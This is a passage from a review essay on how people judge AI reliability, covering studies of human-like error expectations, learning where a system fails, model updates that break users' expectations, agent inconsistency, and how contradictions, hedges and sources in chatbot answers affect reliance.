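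In the next stage, participants saw whether ChatGPT had answered a different question correctly and revised their estimates. A failure lowered their estimates more if that question was easy, and a success raised them more if it was hard. The regression results imply that the difference between a typical easy question and a typical hard one was about five percentage points for failures and about 13 for successes. Success on a hard question may therefore distort people's expectations more than failure on an easy one.

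This kind of distortion can lead to overreliance. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths question to a human or an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% of both easy and hard questions right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give easy questions to humans and hard ones to the AI.

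The researchers gave one group an AI with a name and answers that appeared as if typed by a person. They described it to the other group as a "black box". In the first group, 34% gave the AI every question in their final choice and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the second. Making an AI look human may therefore encourage people to expect a human pattern of errors. The loss in accuracy from using the AI alone was modest in this case. On ten questions of each kind, it would get 13.2 right on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

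In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people also expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to average human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices. These choices had no right answers, so people seem to expect AI to share human preferences, as well as to find the same tasks difficult.

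Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, but some were much stranger than others. For example, a person asked which brand of car seat to buy might mistakenly explain where to install the seat, but would not give advice on baby food. Parents' estimates of the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the strange answers than after the reasonable ones. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% chose the chatbot after strange answers and 49% after reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) later used it.

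Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but the participants saw only mistakes. They had no way of knowing that a chatbot could confuse car seats with baby food and still answer most other questions well, so the strange mistakes led them to underestimate it.

### Generalising from one answer to another

People ask an AI about many subjects and have to decide when its performance on one question predicts its performance on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, maths and logic puzzles.

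For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. They sensibly saw little connection between a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. Wrong answers changed expectations more often than right ones. A statistical model fitted to the judgements predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong one would probably lower them.

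Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how this can make a more capable model less reliable in use. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. After testing the models, a user gives the first only arithmetic, but gives the second all three kinds of question because it solved the hardest ones. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets 100 right, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. Whether the second is worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

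Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's confidence matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. When they weighted wrong answers heavily enough to represent a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. At that setting, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so the gap is about one percentage point of confidence, and the score barely reflects that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. The researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions, so the gap could also be due to chance.

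These models are all old now, and their particular failures are mainly of historical interest. For example, the researchers found that Llama-2 could track players' positions in one football puzzle but not in another with nearly the same wording. In April 2026, Anthis and colleagues still described AI as having a "jagged frontier", meaning that it fails at some things people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard. But their examples, such as miscounting the letters in common words, came from papers published in 2023 and 2024.

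Some newer evidence suggests that models and people find different things hard. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes a test in which researchers asked more than 20 models, including GPT-5, which launched in 2025, to estimate how difficult students would find exam questions in medicine, English and maths. The estimates barely matched the difficulty real students had experienced. But a model can misjudge what students find hard and still answer every question correctly, so the test does not measure how often current models fail at easy tasks. If such failures have become rare, users will have fewer chances to learn where they occur.

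### Bidding to use an unreliable diagram tool

Most of the research so far measured what people believed about an AI after it failed at an easy task, but Anthis and colleagues measured how much 577 US adults would pay to use it. In the first phase, participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind people use in project planning. The simplest had three boxes in a line, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch and the written request, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five diagrams, choosing either the simplest or the most complex ones.

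Participants then saw a summary of the tool's results and bid for the chance to use it on eight new diagrams. They wrote the requests themselves and earned 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy under these rules is to bid what a try is worth, so someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, and who doesn't mind risk or effort, should bid 30 cents.

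| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Value of a try if the success rate stays the same | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| One | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors significantly lowered bids, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that easy errors would lower bids more than hard ones, but the average bids, $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, were not significantly different. The gap between easy and hard errors was also not significantly larger when people saw several errors instead of one.

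The researchers chose their sample size to detect differences of about five cents in bids, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size that Dreyfuss and Raux found. Dreyfuss and Raux estimated that an easy failure lowered expectations by about five percentage points more than a hard one, which would lower a bid by at most 2.5 cents. Bids also responded weakly in general. Twenty extra percentage points of errors reduced the value of a try by ten cents but reduced bids by only about three cents, perhaps because participants doubted that they could write good requests. At that rate, a five-point fall in expectations would lower bids by less than a cent.

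A questionnaire gives some support to the idea that easy errors affected participants' beliefs but had little effect on their bids. Participants answered questions before and after the experiment about how useful they expected AI to be, and easy errors had a significantly worse effect on their answers than hard errors.

Another comparison is only weak evidence that easy errors lowered bids more than hard ones. People who saw three easy errors bid two cents less than people who saw five hard ones, and the researchers counted this as support for their prediction that easy errors are at least as bad as two additional hard errors. But the test allowed a margin of five cents, more than two additional errors lowered bids on average, so it would probably have come out the same way if difficulty had made no difference. The equivalent test for one easy error against three hard ones narrowly failed.

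The successes that participants saw could also have cancelled out the effect of easy errors. Everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so a tool that failed on the simple ones succeeded on the complex ones. In the teacher example, a pupil who answers one easy and one hard question and passes only one of them has a 35% chance of being strong, whichever one it is. The chances are equal because a strong pupil's odds of passing are six times a weak pupil's on both kinds of question. With other numbers, one pattern could look somewhat worse. But someone who judges AI entirely by human standards might still have little reason to bid less after easy errors if she has also seen the tool do well on hard tasks.

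Participants could also easily notice the hard errors, because the researchers showed them every result and then summarised the number of failures. If easy errors do more harm in other studies mainly because people overlook the hard ones, the difference should be smaller in this study. The diagrams may also have been too similar in difficulty. Seven connected boxes take longer to draw than three, but most adults could draw either, whereas about three-quarters of the people who tried the hard maths questions in the earlier experiment failed to answer them correctly.

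Anthis and colleagues favour an explanation that distinguishes alignment from clarity. A tool's errors are aligned if they fall where the user expected them, and clear if she can tell with some certainty what the tool can and can't do. Users don't need a tool to resemble a person. They rely on a calculator because they know it is far better than any human at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. In the experiment, errors on easy tasks were less aligned than errors on hard ones, but both patterns were about equally clear. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the failures were grouped at the beginning or the end.

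Prior expectations might affect people who know less about AI more. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. They also bid nine cents less than people who followed AI more closely and saw the same five easy errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

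To separate clarity from alignment, they propose making some errors harder to predict by placing them at random or linking them to an inconspicuous feature, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors are unclear than on one whose errors are clear but fall on easy tasks.

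## Learning where a system fails, and what updates undo

Anthis and colleagues suggested that people can rely on a tool whose errors look strange if they know where to expect them. Users are seldom told where a tool fails, so they have to infer it from the mistakes they see. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2019) studied how well people do this when the error boundary is simple, complicated or blurred.

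### An assembly line with an unreliable adviser

Participants played a game in which they decided whether objects of different shapes, sizes and colours on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and they could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The kinds of object that counted as defective were chosen at random, so participants couldn't use their own judgement. They could earn a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

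One mistake cancels four successes, so accepting pays only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right.

In the simplest versions, Marvin erred on every object that fitted a short rule, such as "small circle", and on no others. One participant's log shows how she learned this rule. After a costly mistake, she began to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and lost more money. She then learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds. Her early rule was too narrow, but people can also start with one that is too broad, such as overriding Marvin on all small objects.

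Scores were lower when the rule for Marvin's errors had two parts ("red squares or small circles") than when it had one ("red squares"). They also generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because participants had more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance. However, the lower scores with two-part rules are evidence of poorer learning only if Marvin erred about equally often under both kinds of rule, and a two-part rule may cover more objects. If every combination of two colours, shapes and sizes were equally common, Marvin would get a quarter of the objects wrong under the one-part rule and half under the two-part rule. Even someone who knew both rules perfectly would then earn a third less under the two-part rule.

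The researchers also made the errors partly random.

| Chance of an error if the object fits the rule | Chance of an error on other objects | Participants' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | Improved over time |
| 70% | 0% | Improved over time, but the rule was harder to learn |
| 85% | 15% | Hardly improved; about half chose the best action |

Errors on both sides of the boundary seem to have made the boundary very hard to learn, but they also made it less worth learning. In cases outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice now earned an average of one cent (85% × 4 − 15% × 16) instead of four, so even someone who knew the rule had little reason to accept the advice.

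Each condition had 25 online workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried but never found the rule, in which case the results overstate how well people learn error boundaries.

### Earning more with a less accurate system

A system whose errors follow a simple pattern can be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors are unpredictable. Suppose 100 objects pass along the line, 20 of them small circles, with the same payoffs as in the game. One hypothetical system is 80% accurate and errs only on the small circles, getting every one of them wrong. Another is 90% accurate, but its errors are random.

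| Earnings from 100 objects (invented example) | 80% accurate, errs on small circles | 90% accurate, errs at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | $0 | $2.00 |
| Compute the small circles, accept the rest | $3.20 | $1.60 |

The less accurate system is worth nothing to a user who doesn't know its rule, but it earns $1.20 more than the other system for a user who does. The other system would have to be 96% accurate to match those earnings.

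The advantage depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer lost four cents instead of 16, both systems would earn $3.20, and if it lost less, the more accurate system would earn more. The user also needs a dependable alternative for the objects she doesn't accept, and she has to recognise a small circle without much effort. If she had to measure each object, the time lost might outweigh the errors avoided.

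Learning the rule also costs money. She could accept at most seven wrong recommendations while learning it and still come out ahead over 100 objects. This calculation assumes that the system keeps failing in the same place, just as an operator can correct for a pump fault only while it stays constant.

### Updates that break a user's rule

Developers often replace a system with a more accurate version, which may fail where the old one didn't. In a companion study, Bansal and colleagues found that such an update can make the human-AI team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of that study, frames the problem as keeping an updated system compatible with what its users have learned to expect.

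They measure compatibility as the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

compatibility = inputs that both versions get right ÷ inputs that the old version gets right

Suppose the user has learned to override the 80%-accurate system on small circles, and its developer can replace it with one of two new versions.

| Invented example, 100 objects | Old version | Version A | Version B |
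|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on | All 20 small circles | All 10 large squares | The 15 small circles that are blue |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Compatibility with the old version | – | 87.5% | 100% |
| Earnings if the user keeps her old rule | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.20 |
| Earnings once she learns the new rule | $3.20 | $3.60 | $3.40 |

Version A is the most accurate, but it costs her $2.00 for every 100 objects until she notices that the errors have moved. After that, she earns 40 cents more per 100 objects than with the old version, so she needs 500 objects to recover each $2.00 she lost. If the developer updates the system again before then, she may never benefit. A new user has no old rule to unlearn, so she avoids this loss.

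Developers can make a new version more compatible with the old one by adding a penalty during training for errors on inputs that the old version got right. A heavier penalty keeps more of the old version's correct answers, but may make the new version less accurate overall. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in image classifiers. Its method reduces new errors on the categories a classifier already knew, but may make the classifier worse at newly added ones.

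The compatibility measure counts all the old version's successes equally, whether or not anyone relied on them. But a new error does little harm if the user would have checked that answer anyway.

### Railway signallers who know their system

Participants in the assembly-line game worked with Marvin for less than a day. By contrast, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers who all had at least five years' experience with Automated Route Setting. This system sets the routes for trains and decides which of several late trains goes first. It doesn't show in advance which route it will choose, so signallers have to predict its decisions and step in when they expect a bad one.

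A researcher sat beside each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, though intervention ranged from 1% to 19%. They also rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system. Balfe and colleagues then compared signallers who intervened more than others observed at the same workstation with those who intervened less.

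People who intervened less were more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also trusted it more and were less likely to call it "very unpredictable". The groups did not differ in their agreement with the three statements about the system's competence, or with the statements that it was "very consistent" and that it always made the same decision in the same circumstances. Understanding the system may therefore matter more than thinking it consistent.

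The signallers also seem to have known roughly where the system failed. They agreed that it performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. Yet they rarely turned it off completely.

Balfe and colleagues suggest that trust in real systems may differ from trust in laboratory ones, where reliability and competence usually matter most. But laboratory studies often vary a system's reliability, whereas the signallers all used the same system. Their understanding of it could vary much more than its performance, so the study was more likely to find an effect of understanding on trust.

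The evidence is also fairly weak. The comparison of high and low intervention involved only 13 people. The 19 statements can each be compared with monitoring, intervention and time spent on other things, which makes 57 comparisons. Nine were significant, and about three would be expected by chance. One signaller intervened far more in one session than in another at the same workstation, although both ran smoothly, so a single session may be a poor guide to someone's habits. It's unclear whether understanding the system leads people to leave it alone or whether leaving it alone helps them learn how it works. The researchers also didn't judge whether each intervention was a good idea, so the study can't show that signallers with a better understanding relied on the system more appropriately.

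### Different results from the same request

Learning where a system fails is harder with language models because the same request can succeed one time and fail the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. A user could learn to expect success on those 36% and failure on the 22% it never completed. On the remaining 42%, the user could not predict the result from the task alone.

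In tests of three smaller models, removing the randomness from how they chose words did not stop any of them from sometimes failing on tasks they had completed before. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 13% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 21% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third.

Unclear instructions caused some of the variation. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61% to 67%. The researchers used the scoring program to write these clarifications, which a real user couldn't do, but users who say exactly what they want may still get more consistent results.

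Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency more widely. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in two sets, one of general research tasks and one of customer-service requests. Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

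They also reworded each request without changing its meaning, as "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". Some models did noticeably worse with the new wording, though the latest ones were generally a little less sensitive to it. Bansal and colleagues had described how such sensitivity can make errors look random. If two inputs differ for the model but look the same to the user, she can't see why one succeeds and the other fails. So even a model that always gave the same answer to the same words could seem erratic to a user who varies their wording.

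An agent could help by indicating which of its results are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and found that recent models' average confidence matched their success rates better than earlier models' did. But on the general research tasks, the ratings were not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user find the 20% of tasks it failed.

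### New versions of the same model

People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface may have little say over when it changes. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured how much an update can alter individual answers. They gave successive versions of several models the same instructions for grading how relevant passages were to search queries, then compared the grades with human ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over their two sets of passages, along with Bansal and colleagues' compatibility measure applied to the results.

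| Update | Grades matching the human ones, before and after | Grades that became wrong | Approximate compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58% → 37% | 28.0% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% → 58% | 5.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 48% → 49% | 2.3% | 95% |

The compatibility estimates assume that the third column is a share of all grades. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the old version's correct grades, but their accuracy figures for GPT fit only if it is a share of all grades.

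The Flash Lite update could mislead a user, since the model improved overall but got wrong about one in ten of the cases it had previously got right. The GPT update did badly here, but the same update raised accuracy from about 45% to 48% when the instructions broke each judgement into smaller questions. An update can therefore harm one use of a model and help another. Some of the smaller changes might also be ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the test on the Gemini Flash models, overall accuracy barely moved, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions.

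Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found similar losses in five updates of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved. In another test, a new model chose the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, although its predecessor had correctly chosen the blue whale.

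On multiple-choice questions, new errors tended to fall where the old version had been unsure, which helps because a careful user might already check those answers. On the programming problems, the old version's confidence was little better than chance at predicting which solutions the update would break. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old version also got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right.

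### Whether users notice and adapt

These measurements show that language models vary, but none of them involved users, so they don't show how people respond. There is less research on people's responses, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises several studies of how people react to updates. In one, users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. Another found that telling people about an update could help repair trust after failures. If trust stays high after a harmful update, the main danger is overreliance. This fits the assembly-line example, in which the user loses money because she keeps accepting answers that used to be right. But these findings concern trust, and people might check a system more often without changing their opinion of it.

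The assembly-line results may also overstate how quickly chatbot users would adapt. Participants learned the result of each decision immediately, and the objects had only a few features. By the time a chatbot user discovers a mistake, the provider may have changed the model, and she can't tell whether the mistake came from the old version, the new one, her wording or chance.

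## Contradictions, hedged wording and sources in chatbot answers

People who never learn which of a chatbot's answers were wrong can still look for clues in the answers themselves. An answer may contradict itself, sound unsure or cite a source that doesn't support it. These clues are useful only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones and people notice them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person worked through three factual or maths questions while thinking aloud. Participants accepted 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. Their average confidence was about 6 out of 7 for both the right and the wrong answers they accepted.

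People who avoided an error had usually checked something. One noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Another opened a source and discovered that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board. When participants later retried the same questions with follow-up requests such as "Explain step by step", they changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases but became more confident in 19.

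### Explanations and sources for right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 US adults and an invented chatbot called Theta. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers prepared the answers in advance, using ChatGPT for the text and the search tool Perplexity for the links. Participants never learned which answers were right.

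The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

| | Answer only | With an explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Theta's right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Accepted Theta's wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Participants' accuracy, Theta right half the time | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
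| Participants' accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time | 63% | 72% | 69% | 74% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so many participants probably already leaned towards the wrong answer.

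The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when the chatbot, Theta, gave sources without an explanation. But if they kept accepting answers at the same rates and Theta was right more than about 57% of the time, they would do better with both sources and an explanation, because they would accept more of its right answers. If it was right 90% of the time, they would do better still by accepting every answer. A format that reduces overreliance can therefore leave people with more wrong answers overall.

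Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them and 20% for people without links. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A chatbot that cited irrelevant or invented sources might do harm, since some participants wrote that just having links made an answer more credible.

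### Answers that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues also looked for inconsistencies, which they defined as sets of statements that can't all be true at once. They compared every pair of statements in each explanation. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

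Participants accepted 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations, 73% of those with no explanation, and 70% of those with contradictory explanations. The contradictions seem to have made some people more cautious, and they roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Only three questions had contradictory answers, about Brazil, the water content of skin and lungs, and egg-laying mammals, so people may have rejected those answers partly because they knew more about the subjects. Also, no right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't show whether contradictions make people reject right answers too.

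Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, addressed both problems. They used the same 12 questions but wrote four explanations for each, so that right and wrong answers both came in consistent and contradictory versions. In August 2025, they showed 604 US adults, all of whom used language models at most twice a week, two answers of each kind without sources.

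| | Consistent explanation | Contradictory explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted Theta's answer | 85% | 62% |
| Participants' accuracy | 45% | 45% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 22% | 43% |
| Time per question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

In one study, contradictions in chatbot answers made people much less willing to accept them but did not improve people's accuracy. The paper's main text reports that consistency affected accuracy, but the figures in its appendix show no difference.

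Both results can be true because half the contradictory answers were right. On a question with two possible answers, a person gains a point by rejecting a wrong answer and loses one by rejecting a right answer. Chen and colleagues' averages imply roughly these acceptance rates.

| Estimated acceptance | Consistent explanation | Contradictory explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 80% | 57% | −23 points |
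| Theta wrong | 90% | 67% | −23 points |

The estimates could be off by a few points because the researchers calculated acceptance and accuracy with separate statistical models, but the contradictions clearly made people about equally suspicious of right and wrong answers. The benefit of rejecting more wrong answers was therefore cancelled out by rejecting more right ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every extra rejection helped because only wrong answers contained contradictions.

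Participants often had no way to tell which half of a contradiction to believe. One question asked whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. The right but contradictory explanation gave 7 seconds and later mentioned around 30, while the wrong one gave 30 and later mentioned about 7. Someone who didn't know the answer would see the same two numbers either way. Simple division could resolve the contradiction about Brazil, but resolving this one required more information.

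Chen and colleagues had also shown most participants a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos did not significantly change how often people accepted Theta's answers overall. But people who saw the "machines" video accepted only 57% of the contradictory answers, and the researchers suggest that thinking of models as machines may help people stay vigilant. Half of the contradictory answers were right, however, so rejecting more of them is not in itself an improvement.

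### What a contradiction is worth as a warning

Outside the experiment, right answers probably contradict themselves less often than wrong ones. How useful a contradiction is as a warning depends on the size of that difference, just as the usefulness of an alarm depends on how many alarms are true. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions that each have two possible answers. It gets 100 wrong, and a quarter of those wrong answers contain a contradiction, as in Kim and colleagues' small sample.

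| Share of right answers with a contradiction (invented) | Contradictory answers | Share of these that are wrong | Net effect of 23% more rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 100% | 6 more correct decisions |
| 2% | 43 | 58% | 2 more |
| 10% | 115 | 22% | 15 fewer |

If more than about 3% of right answers contradicted themselves, the extra rejections would do more harm than good. Kim and colleagues' sample is too small to show whether the true share is above or below that. They found no contradictions in 12 right answers, which is compatible with a rate as high as one in five.

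A contradiction is a better reason to check an answer than to reject it. In the 2% row, a user who checked all 43 contradictory answers would find 25 errors, while one who checked 43 answers at random would find about four. Even in the 10% row, a contradictory answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong as the average answer. Chen and colleagues' participants wrote follow-up questions twice as often after a contradiction. But they had only a prepared answer without sources, so the experiment may understate how much a contradiction helps someone who can investigate it.

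Wrong answers without contradictions may be the larger danger. In this example, 75 of the 100 wrong answers are consistent throughout, and a user who treats consistency as a sign of accuracy would accept all 75. Kim and colleagues point out that people may also overlook contradictions in long or technical answers. The answers in their study were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge.

### Several answers to the same question

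Contradictions can also appear between answers when someone repeats a question. Most chatbots show only one answer at a time, so users won't see the disagreement unless they ask again. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more generated passages in reply to an information-seeking question. Inconsistencies between the passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities but improved their understanding of the information. The improvement was greater for people who read two passages than for those who read three.

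This result is more encouraging than Chen and colleagues' later one, but the two experiments measured different things, and someone can understand a set of passages better without choosing the right answer more often. Chen and colleagues also put their contradictions inside single answers, which readers may simply find muddled. Readers can more easily see what a disagreement is about when it is between two separate passages.

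Agreement between answers can also mislead people. Some participants who thought aloud in a study by Kim and colleagues said they became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer. That confidence may be unjustified, because repeating a question can expose errors that vary between attempts but makes stable errors look better supported than they are. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a model always answers 800 correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 100, and gets the other 100 right half the time. A user who asks each question once receives 150 wrong answers. If she asks each question twice, the two answers disagree on 50 questions, and her first answer was wrong on only 25 of them. The other 125 wrong answers are repeated the second time.

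### Confident prose, hedges and length

When a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, users can't tell from its tone where it tends to make errors, even if the underlying model has some information about which answers are doubtful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For short answers to trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and measured the probability it assigned to "true". Participants read the model's explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

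The researchers looked for two kinds of gap. There is a calibration gap when people's confidence matches the model's accuracy less closely than the model's own confidence does, and a discrimination gap when people are worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and always sounds sure. A user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is 20 points too confident on average, and her estimates don't help her choose which answers to check. Now suppose the model hedges 50 of its answers, 35 of which are wrong, and sounds sure of the rest. She can then find 35 of the 40 errors by checking only the hedged answers.

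In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style and tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected the models' usual performance would have been too optimistic however the explanations sounded. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

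In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. Both the wording and the length changed people's estimates. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though those answers weren't more accurate. The researchers then looked at how people would judge the answers if the wording always matched the model's confidence, and found that both gaps became smaller.

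Hedges can help in this way only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The models in these experiments are old, but their confidence could at least partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that this isn't always true of newer agents. If a model can't identify its doubtful answers, better wording can't reveal them.

Other experiments also suggest that signs of doubt reduce reliance without always helping people judge which answers to rely on. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which highlighting the words a model was least sure of reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them tell good answers from bad ones. Simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen could be effective.

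People can also miss a chatbot's errors when it shows that it has listened to them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation within a week. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement.

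Users were especially likely to accept a mistake about something the chatbot had asked them about. For example, the chatbot might ask whether a user wanted help installing a lock, and when she said yes, recommend an installer who couldn't come within the week she had specified. Because the recommendation included the help she wanted, the missed deadline may have been easier to overlook.

Factual errors may be even harder to notice. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each reviewed one answer that broke a requirement in their instructions and another that contradicted its own supporting source. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the factual error. People could find the broken requirement by rereading their instructions, but they had to open a source to find the factual error.

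These results make people's reports of their own experience hard to interpret. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from chatbots. Among those who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across such answers, and some said they had noticed because an answer was inconsistent or conflicted with common sense. About half said their trust had not changed, while 31% described a significant loss. Some of that 31% had never heard of the problem and seem to have lost trust when the survey showed them an example. People can report only the errors they noticed, so fluent and consistent errors are probably missing from their accounts.

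### Lower trust without less reliance

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail to make unsupported statements easier to spot. It breaks a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the papers. It then marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

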